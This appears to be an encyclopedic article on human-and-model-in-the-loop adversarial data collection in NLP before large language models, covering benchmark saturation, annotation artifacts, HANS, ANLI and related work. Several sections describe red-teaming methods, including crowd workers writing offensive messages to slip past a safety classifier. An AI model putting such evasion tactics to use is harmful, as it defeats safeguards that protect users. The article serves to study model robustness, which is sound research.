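# Human-and-model-in-the-loop adversarial data collection in language research before large language models

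## Why high benchmark scores stopped being trusted

In adversarial data collection, people write examples for testing and training language models, and a live model answers each one as they write. They earn a reward when the model gets an example wrong and other people agree on the right answer. Language researchers developed the practice between about 2015 and 2022, before large language models became the usual object of study. In the same years, some of them wrote lists of individual behaviours to test, as in the CheckList method. Researchers took up both practices because they had lost confidence in benchmarks.

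A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare systems by score. In this period, researchers usually gathered a large pool of examples from one source by one procedure, then divided it. They trained a model on the larger part, the training set, and scored it on the test set, which was held out of training. This split guards against memorising but not against patterns that run through the whole pool. If the people who wrote the examples had a habit, it appears in both parts, and a model that learns it scores higher as a result.

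### Two tasks and their scores

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is "A cyclist is mending a tyre beside a canal", the hypothesis "A person is mending a tyre" must be true (entailment), "The cyclist is sleeping" must be false (contradiction), and "The cyclist is late for work" could be true or false (neutral).

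*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which had 570,152 sentence pairs and was about a hundred times larger than any earlier resource of its kind. About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The training and test sets share no source captions, but the same procedure produced both.

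Within two years, the best models were a few points short of human accuracy on SNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) responded with MultiNLI, presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports and travel guides. The training set covers only five of these genres, so half of the test set comes from those five ("matched") and half from the other five ("mismatched"). ESIM, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MultiNLI. MultiNLI's sources were more varied than SNLI's, but its writers received much the same instructions.

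In extractive question answering, a system answers a question by selecting a span of words from a given passage. For example, if the passage contains the sentence "The bridge opened in May 1932 after six years of work" and the question is "When did the bridge open?", the reference answer is "May 1932". The standard dataset was SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowd workers wrote 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted the answers. The researchers assigned the articles at random to training, development and test sets.

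Two scores measure a selected answer. Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference, leaving aside punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If a system selects "in May 1932", its EM is 0. Two of its three words are in the reference (a precision of 2/3), and both words of the reference are in its answer (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

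F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

When a question has several reference answers, only the best match counts. The dataset score is the average over all questions, usually given as a percentage. People scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the first version of SQuAD. Most of their errors were differences in how much text to include in the answer. For example, one person marked "monsoon trough" and another marked "movement of the monsoon trough".

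### How quickly the benchmarks filled up

Scores jumped in late 2018. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a network that first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text by filling in hidden words from the words on either side. Researchers then adapt it to a particular task by adding one output layer and training it further. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT was "significantly undertrained" and got better results by training the same kind of network more thoroughly. When researchers later asked people to fool a model, they usually used one of these two.

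The effect was clearest on GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built from nine existing language tasks. According to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), they had considered solving it beyond the reach of current methods. The best score at launch, in April 2018, was 70.0. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports a best score of 83.9 by 24 May 2019 and puts human performance at 87.1. By early July 2019, the best score was 88.4. GLUE had reached saturation, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates better systems from worse ones.

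The human score was a deliberately conservative estimate of human ability. Nangia and Bowman hired non-experts, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority answer of five workers. At spotting duplicate questions from the website Quora, the best model beat these workers by 13 points of F1, but it had trained on 364,000 examples. On a set of pronoun puzzles with only 634 training pairs and no simple cues, the workers led by about 30 points.

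*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) offered an immediate replacement for GLUE, with eight tasks chosen for their difficulty. Its best BERT-based system scored 71.5, against a human estimate of 89.8. Wang and colleagues expected the gap to be hard to close, but it lasted about twenty months. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for a combination of models, which was at the top of the leaderboard on 6 January 2021.

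A lead of a tenth of a point is weak evidence about who understands English better. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that such human baselines are unreliable, and notes that some rest on 100 test examples and a majority vote of five workers. On a task scored by accuracy, one different answer in a sample of that size changes the human score by a full point and the average over eight tasks by 0.125 points, which is more than the single model's margin.

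### Guessing the label without the premise

A more damaging doubt concerned what the models had learned. Judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis requires reading both, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than always choosing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* using fastText, a simple off-the-shelf classifier that counts words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, compared with about 35%.

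The explanation lies with the writers. A crowd worker who must produce three sentences quickly falls back on recipes, and each recipe leaves an annotation artifact, an unintended pattern that gives the label away. To find the patterns, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label, which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

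PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" and "never", as well as "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity. Neutral sentences tended to add a purpose or a cause. Entailed sentences were shorter and used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Some of these patterns probably came from the SNLI researchers' own instructions, which paired a sample premise about two dogs running through a field with the sample entailment "There are animals outdoors".

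A crude classifier's ability to use these clues does not prove that better models use them, so Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three strong NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The model still did far better than guessing on the hard examples, so it had learned something besides the artifacts, though less than its overall scores of 86.5% and 77.0% suggested.

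Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, extended the check to ten datasets, using a neural network instead of fastText. On six of them, the network clearly beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The largest gain was on SNLI, where it scored 69.0% against the baseline's 34.3%. It gained nothing on several datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs, which fits the idea that free writing is the main source of clues. Clues also appeared in a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from older annotations, where the network scored 86.6% from the hypothesis alone, above the best published result for systems that also read the premise.

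Deleting the easy examples after collection is a poor remedy. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a clue to those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested intervening while people write the examples, for instance with an adversarial system that flags overused writing strategies.

### Word overlap in place of inference

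A model that does read the premise can still take shortcuts in interpreting it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected three such shortcuts and built HANS, a test set on which each shortcut fails.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
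| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) gives a reason to suspect that models trained on MultiNLI rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. In the training set, 2,158 pairs fit this shortcut and 261 contradict it, so a model can rely on it and still get most of these pairs right. To test three such shortcuts, the paper uses five sentence templates where each shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template produces 1,000 examples, 30,000 in all, with vocabulary chosen to keep every sentence plausible.

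The researchers trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI, and all four did well on its ordinary test. HANS has two labels, so chance is 50%. All four models were almost always right on HANS examples where the shortcut holds, but mostly scored below 10% where it misleads. BERT did better than the others on some types of sentence pair. It was right in 39% of cases like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". When the subject and object swapped places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it was right 0% of the time.

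HANS is not easy for people either. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But while the models' errors were nearly all on non-entailments, the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so they were not following the shortcuts.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples of the same thirty types to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS. BERT also gained slightly on MultiNLI, from 84.1% to 84.4%. This suggests that the training data was the main problem, since the same networks could learn the distinctions from examples that required them. But the fix was only partial. When the researchers left out passive examples with true entailments but kept the misleading ones, BERT got every example of the omitted type wrong, apparently because it had learned that a passive premise entails nothing.

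### A misleading sentence in the passage

Word overlap had already misled question answering models. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the end of SQuAD passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program first replaced key words with opposites or closely related words, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". It then chose a fake answer of the right grammatical type, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to produce the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and other workers removed any sentence that was still faulty or contradicted the true answer. Jia and Liang then used whichever of the remaining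 versions, up to five per question, made the model perform worst.

The attack reduced the average F1 of sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from 75.4 to 36.4. In a second version, a search procedure assembled ten-word strings of gibberish, with many of the words taken from the question, and the average F1 of four models fell to 6.7.

People's scores also fell on the grammatical sentences, from 92.6 F1 to 79.5. Most of that drop comes from counting only the worst of several attempts, since answering five versions of a question gives a person more chances to slip. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the questions had become unfair. With a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while the sixteen models averaged about 47. People and models also made different kinds of errors. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely were wrong, they took their answer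 from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

Retraining the reading model BiDAF on such examples raised its score on the altered passages from 34.8 to 70.4 F1, but the model had learned to ignore last sentences and a short list of names. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2.

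All sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested predate BERT, which in 2018 reached 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, above the 91.2 they reported for humans. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether pretraining removed the fault. BERT's results on HANS are better evidence, and they are not encouraging.

### Brittle models and short-lived benchmarks

HANS and the distractor sentences could expose only weaknesses that researchers already suspected. In each case, researchers wrote templates or rules to target a suspected weakness, and a model trained on examples generated from them could improve on the test while keeping much of that weakness.

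In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) linked this brittleness to a second problem, that benchmarks were becoming obsolete faster. By their count, systems took around 15 years to approach human performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 7 to surpass it on the photographs of ImageNet. GLUE lasted little more than a year. A harder fixed test would last for a while before becoming obsolete too. They proposed addressing both problems by asking people to write examples that the current best model gets wrong, training a stronger model on the results, and repeating the process with the new model.

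## Early contests between people and models, up to 2019

The idea of paying people to defeat a model came from online advertising and was eight years old by then. Advertisers do not want to appear beside hate speech or pornography, so firms use classifiers to screen web pages for such content. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost looked for a way to find the pages that such a classifier gets wrong. They presented a first version at a 2011 workshop, which is the source of the figures below, and published a journal article in 2015.

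Checking pages at random is an impractical way to find the hate speech that the classifier misses, because hate speech is so rare. Suppose that one page in 1,000 contains it and that the classifier correctly labels 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it. Among 20,000 pages, 20 would contain hate speech and the classifier would miss one. People would have to read all 20,000 pages to be sure of finding it, and they would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

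### Rewarding confident errors

A classifier gives each decision a confidence score. Errors made with low confidence are called "known unknowns", because the low score signals that the decision may be wrong, while errors made with high confidence are called "unknown unknowns". Firms often look for errors by having people label the cases on which the model is least certain, so they miss the confident errors.

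The contest took several attempts to design. At first, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, submitted the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. Trusted judges then checked the pages, and the workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers began showing the classifier's decision immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which are easy to find. Some cheated by disputing every decision. The researchers therefore asked for missed hate speech and false alarms in separate tasks.

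Finally, they tied workers' pay to the classifier's confidence. A worker earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error that the judges confirmed. The bonus was proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, so only errors made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full amount.

The hate speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted to fool it, and a classifier for adult content misclassified just over 25%. When people instead checked samples spread evenly over the range of confidence scores, they found errors in 9% and 16% of the pages, respectively. Hunting for a page takes more work than judging one, so these percentages do not show which method finds errors more efficiently. The severity of the errors is better evidence for the contest. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had passed an objectionable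 page as harmless with 100% confidence, while the sampled errors were mostly near misses.

A new classifier trained on some of the errors the workers found did well on the rest, so these errors had patterns in common. It did poorly on the errors found by sampling, which suggests that the two methods uncovered different weaknesses. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later proposed giving workers more guidance by deriving readable rules that approximate a model's confident decisions and asking for cases that contradict them.

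### What the writers could see

The workers in Beat the Machine searched for existing pages. Language researchers instead asked people to write or alter text, and had to decide how much to tell them about the model.

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes that year's Build It Break It contest, which borrowed its format from a computer security competition. "Builders" supplied systems that judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. "Breakers" studied the systems' output on a set of practice sentences, then took other review sentences and made a small change to each, without seeing how the systems answered the new sentences. One sample pair was "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!", both positive, where a system might read "mad" as a complaint. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence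 right and the other wrong, because only then does the change reveal a limit of the system's ability.

The breakers were research teams competing for a ranking. A team's score was the average, over all systems, of

(system's accuracy on the practice sentences) × (share of the team's pairs that broke it)

so breaking a good system counted for more. Each of the six systems broke on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. One change broke all six: a film "a little too willing" to indulge its own weirdness became one "just willing enough" to do so, which turns the criticism into mild praise.

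Two breaker teams used machines. One trained a program to choose which words to replace, with some human supervision, and scored 19.3. The other generated new sentences with a neural network, picked 100 by hand and scored 7.5. The other two teams relied on their knowledge of language and scored 31.2 and 28.7. Four teams are too few to settle whether people or programs make better attackers. The breakers also supplied their own labels. Ettinger and colleagues found some of these labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check disputed ones in future contests. A parallel contest on a harder task, finding who did what to whom in a sentence, attracted only one breaker team and no outside builders.

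In *Mastering the Dungeon*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had writers work with a live model, though the aim was to teach it. Their procedure, Mechanical Turker Descent, was a text adventure game in which each worker trained a pet dragon to follow orders. The worker played out up to four actions, such as going to the forest and giving a ring to a troll, and then typed a command that should produce them. The game immediately ran the current model on the command and showed the worker whether the model already got it right. Thirty workers took part in each of five rounds.

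At the end of a round, the researchers trained a separate model for each worker, using that worker's examples and the shared data from earlier rounds. They scored it mainly on the examples of the worker's rivals:

score of worker i = [ m × (sum of accuracies on each rival's examples) + t × (accuracy on the shared test set) ] / [ (N − 1) × m + t ]

Here N is the number of workers, t is the size of the shared test set, and m is the size of the smallest contribution from any worker. Using m keeps a prolific rival from dominating the score. The top scorers received a cash bonus, and everyone's examples then joined the shared data. Easy examples did not help a worker win, since the worker's own model learned nothing from them and they raised rivals' scores. Bizarre examples did not help either, because a model trained on them learned little that applied to other workers' examples.

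For the same total pay, the game produced a model that carried out 41.8% of test commands correctly, compared with 33.4% for a model trained on ordinary data, which workers wrote for a fixed sum per example. Live feedback explains only part of this gain. With ten examples per worker in each round, accuracy was 40.2% with feedback and 38.6% without it, and repeated training runs varied by about a point. Most of the improvement therefore came from the competition, which also led workers to write about 30% more examples when the researchers lifted the limit. The gain was largest on long commands, with accuracy rising from 9.4% to 22.6% on those that needed four actions. On single actions, the model trained on ordinary data did slightly better.

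Quiz enthusiasts were the writers who saw the most of the model's workings. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) used Quizbowl, a competition for school and university teams. Each question is a paragraph whose clues run from obscure to obvious, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As a writer typed, the screen showed the model's five best guesses, where in the question it first had the right answer, and the words that mattered most to its guess. For a neural network, a word's importance was roughly how much the answer's probability fell when that word was removed.

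In one example, an author wrote a question about Brahms. The first draft named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, and the model answered correctly. The author replaced the name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", and the model answered Chopin instead. Later, the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" let the model answer correctly again, so the author translated the title into German.

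The 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions, 807 against a search engine that matched words and 406 against a neural network. They competed for prizes, which went to questions used in live matches, and could submit a question even if it did not fool the system. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them to experienced players, mixed with 60 from a national school championship. The players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the championship ones, and they interrupted the new ones earlier. The models did much worse on the new questions. The accuracy of one network that no author had targeted fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on the first batch.

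Questions written against the search engine were also difficult for the neural networks, but those written against the neural network were barely harder than usual for the search engine. Some of the difficulty came from missing facts, since 26% of a sample of 100 questions used clues that were new to the models. In the same sample, 38% paraphrased familiar clues and 25% required several steps of reasoning. In a live match on questions written against the search engine, a human team beat the best Quizbowl system of the time 300–30. The same system had beaten a comparable team 475–200 on ordinary questions.

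### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, applied the contest to chatbot safety. They cited Tay, a chatbot that its developers shut down after users goaded it into offensive language. A classifier that screens messages is one defence, but people will try to get around it. Dinan and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, asked workers to write offensive messages that the classifier would miss, then retrained it on those messages and repeated the process. The workers did not have to provoke a chatbot into producing offensive language.

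The first classifier was a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. It did well on those comments, with an F1 of 83.4 on the offensive ones. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and recall, the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags. Workers tried to write messages that the classifier would mark as safe but that they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance, and they saw the result immediately. Each worker could win up to five points, with two tries for each. The points had no cash value, though workers could receive a bonus for good effort.

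Each round ended with 1,000 successful messages. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one, which had trained on the messages from all earlier rounds. Workers averaged 4.56 points out of five in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of attempted messages that succeeded fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then to 18.3%. In the third round, about 83% of the workers' messages would still have passed the original classifier, while about 19% passed the newest one, so the workers had not lost their skill.

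These figures rest on each writer's own judgement that a message was offensive, so they are not verified model error rates. Two other workers checked every safe message in the dataset, but Dinan and colleagues describe no such check for the offensive ones, though they do report that these were clearly offensive.

For comparison, another 3,000 messages came from workers who had the same instructions but no model to beat. A list of common obscenities matched 18.2% of these ordinary messages, but only 2.6% of those from the first adversarial round. Annotators who did not know which messages were which examined 100 of each. They found negation in 23% of the adversarial messages and 12% of the ordinary ones, and figurative language in 19% and 11%, respectively. The adversarial messages also relied more on world knowledge, such as the fact that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

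Dinan and colleagues trained one classifier on the ordinary messages and another on the adversarial ones. They added the Wikipedia comments and nine safe messages for each offensive one to both training sets. The table gives F1 on offensive messages after training on three rounds of data.

| Test messages | Original classifier | Trained on ordinary messages | Trained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
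| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The zeros occur because the adversarial data included only messages that the original classifier had passed as safe. The classifier in the last column has an advantage in the bottom three rows because it had trained on other messages from the same rounds. A fairer comparison uses messages from the third round and two classifiers that had not trained on that round. The one trained only on the first adversarial round scored 32.1, while the one trained on three times as many ordinary messages scored 13.7. Each round's test set contains only 100 offensive messages, so small differences mean little, but this gap of 18.4 points is large.

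The added robustness brought more false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, the classifier trained on all three adversarial rounds had higher recall than the original (86.1% versus 81.5%) but lower precision (71.4% versus 85.3%), so more than a quarter of the comments it flagged were harmless.

The best classifier from the earlier rounds also failed when Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. The workers' average score rose back to 2.89. The classifier still judged each message alone, so it could miss replies such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is harmless until it answers the question "Should I hurt myself?" The researchers collected 3,000 offensive replies and trained new classifiers on them. The best one scored 66.4 when it received the conversation as well as the reply, and 59.0 when it received the reply alone.

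### Filtering in place of live writing

These contests depend on people's patience and invention. Adversarial filtering takes less human effort. Researchers first collect a large pool of examples, then remove those that a chosen model already gets right. Because nobody writes in response to the model, the resulting dataset can't be more inventive than the pool. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *SWAG* to remove the annotation artifacts that human writers leave behind.

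SWAG has 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". Right endings come mostly from real captions. For the wrong ones, a language model generated 1,023 candidates per caption, and a program chose among them in a loop:

1. It divides the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
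2. It trains classifiers on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones, using only matters of style such as length and choice of words.
3. In the test part, it replaces wrong endings that the classifiers spot easily with candidates that they find harder to spot.
4. It repeats the process with a new division, until the classifiers do little better than chance.

Workers then removed gibberish and any generated ending that was too plausible. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best model scored just under 60%. AFLite, a later filtering algorithm, discards whole examples instead of replacing wrong answers.

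SWAG appeared in August 2018, and before the end of the year BERT had scored over 86% on it. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated this result and found that BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. It still scored 74.8% when they removed the context and left only the four endings. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, which was more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions.

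The filter had missed these clues because its classifiers were too weak to use them, but a stronger filter alone would not have solved the problem. When Zellers and colleagues reran the loop with BERT as the filter, BERT's accuracy on SWAG's generated endings never fell below about 75%, because the old language model's text was so unlike human writing that no selection from it could hide the difference. With endings from GPT, a newer language model, accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

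Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag with GPT as the generator and BERT as the filter, and added longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow. People scored 95.6% on its 70,000 questions, and the best model, again BERT, scored 47.3%. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6%, which suggests that it had learned SWAG's peculiarities more than common sense. Zellers and colleagues estimated that, without better algorithms, reaching human accuracy would take a billion hours on a graphics processor. They still expected models to master the dataset eventually, and proposed using the latest models to build a new one whenever that happened.

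Other researchers kept the live model but used it to reject easy questions. For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. Workers could submit only questions that the reading model BiDAF failed to answer. BiDAF was already out of date, but it was the easiest model to run live. They collected 96,567 questions on a budget of $60,000, or about 62 cents each including checks. The best existing system scored 32.7 F1, against 96.4 for experts. For *Quoref*, Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) used a live adversary to collect more than 24,000 questions about which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. The best model scored 70.5 F1, against 93.4 for people. However, *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) found that models could answer many Quoref questions by using shortcuts instead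 of working out these references.

*CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) extended SWAG with 2,800 commonsense questions and set a stricter condition for rewarding the question writers. Models had to answer a question wrongly both before and after training on other questions from the same collection.

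## Adversarial NLI, three rounds against stronger models

Dinan and colleagues ran three rounds against a retrained classifier, but they relied largely on the writers' judgement of what counted as an error. In 2019, Nie and colleagues applied this cycle to natural language inference and had other people check every apparent error. Their team, from the University of North Carolina and Facebook AI Research, included two researchers from the earlier study. Their dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), has about 169,000 examples. They also recorded how often writers fooled the model and how often the checkers agreed with the writers.

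### How a round worked

A worker on Mechanical Turk received a context, which is a premise of several sentences, and a target label. The instructions put the three labels in everyday terms: "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. A round then went as follows:

1. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the target label but that the model might label wrongly.
2. The model labels the hypothesis immediately, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each label.
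3. If the model chose the target label, the worker tries again with the same context and label, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
4. If the model chose a different label, the worker explains why it may have gone wrong.
5. Two other people label the pair. If both agree with the writer, the example is a verified error. If only one does, a third person breaks the tie.
6. When the round is over, the researchers train a new model on the new examples and the older data, and the next round begins.

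Workers earned a bonus for each verified error, and the researchers raised the pay as the rounds became harder.

One worker in round 2 received a Wikipedia passage that defined a melee weapon as "any weapon used in direct hand-to-hand combat" and contrasted it with ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model labelled this as entailment. The worker explained that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat "but NOT ranged". The first and third checkers chose contradiction and the second chose neutral, so the example counted as a verified error. The second checker's answer is defensible, since the passage does not strictly rule out a melee weapon that also works at a distance. One example cannot establish why the model failed, but the passage contains both "ranged"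 and "hand-to-hand combat", so the model may have relied on word overlap, as the models that failed on HANS did.

ANLI's development and test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and whose labels checkers confirmed, in nearly equal numbers for each label. The training set also includes unchecked examples that the model got right, and examples for which two checkers agreed on a different label from the writer's. The researchers discarded examples on which the checkers could not agree.

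### Three adversaries

| Round | Adversary | Adversary's training data | Source of contexts | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 18,946 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 47,460 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides and an older NLI dataset | 102,859 |

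The researchers converted FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence, to the NLI format. In round 3, they used more varied sources to test whether the model's new robustness would carry over to other kinds of text.

For rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seeds, and picked one at random for each attempt by a worker. A single model has quirks that come from the random starting point of its training. Workers who always face the same model may find a quirk and exploit it repeatedly, producing examples that reveal little about other models. With several models, a trick that worked on only one of them would usually fail on the next attempt.

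To keep models from also benefiting from the writers' habits, the researchers reserved some workers for the test set in all three rounds and used none of their writing for training.

### What it took to find an error

Nie and colleagues reported two error rates, both as shares of all the examples that workers wrote. The unverified rate includes every example that the model labeled differently from the writer, and the verified rate includes only those for which the checkers confirmed the writer's label. The fourth column below is 100 divided by the verified rate.

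| Round | Unverified error rate | Verified error rate | Examples per verified error | Mean tries | Mean seconds per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 5.5 | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 12.4 | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3, all sources | 17.47% | 8.60% | 11.6 | 6.4 | 284 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 14.5 | 7.4 | 337 |
| All rounds | 18.54% | 9.52% | 10.5 | 5.7 | 283 |

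The mean number of tries is lower than the number of examples per verified error because a worker stopped at the first apparent error, before anyone had checked it. In round 1, 29.68% of examples were apparent errors, or one in 3.4.

Between rounds 1 and 2, the number of examples needed for one verified error more than doubled. The stronger model probably caused most of this increase, since the contexts came from the same source. However, the researchers also raised the limit on tries from five to ten, which allowed more failed attempts on difficult contexts and may have lowered the error rate.

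The model looks slightly easier to fool in round 3 than in round 2 only because round 3 added new sources. On Wikipedia contexts alone, the verified error rate fell again, from 8.07% to 6.92%. The mean time per verified error fell from 355 seconds in round 2 to 284 in round 3, or 337 on Wikipedia contexts, although Nie and colleagues wrote that it rises over the rounds. The median on Wikipedia contexts was about 189 seconds in both rounds. Workers needed more attempts against the stronger model but not more time, perhaps because they had become quicker at writing them.

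Over the three rounds, checkers confirmed about half of the model's apparent errors (9.52 of 18.54 per 100 examples). The rest are not evidence that the model failed, though its answers were not always correct, since the checkers may have disagreed or settled on a third label. Counting errors without checking them on a task like this one may therefore give nearly twice as many as other people would confirm.

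The overcount also makes up a larger share of apparent errors as the model improves. Subtracting the verified error rate from the unverified rate gives 11.4 unconfirmed errors per 100 examples in round 1 and 8.5 in round 2, a fall of a quarter. The verified rate fell by 56%, so unconfirmed cases rose from 38% of apparent errors to 51%. Even a perfect model would appear to fail whenever a writer chose the wrong label. Unchecked counts therefore make a good model look worse than it is. They also understate its progress, since the unverified rate fell by only 44% between the two rounds.

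Verified errors also make up only about 6% of the 162,865 training examples. The verified rate implies roughly 16,000 such errors in total, and 6,400 of them went into the development and test sets. Most of the other training examples are failed attempts to fool the model, with labels that nobody checked.

### Scores after three rounds

The next table gives accuracy on the three ANLI test sets, on SNLI and on the matched half of MultiNLI. Random guessing would score about 33% on each. XLNet is a pretrained network with a different design from BERT and RoBERTa, and workers never wrote examples against it. "All data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and the three ANLI training sets.

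| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI (round 1 adversary) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and round 1 (round 2 adversary) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa, plus round 2 (round 3 adversary) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
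| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| BERT, all data | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| XLNet, all data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 | 89.6 |

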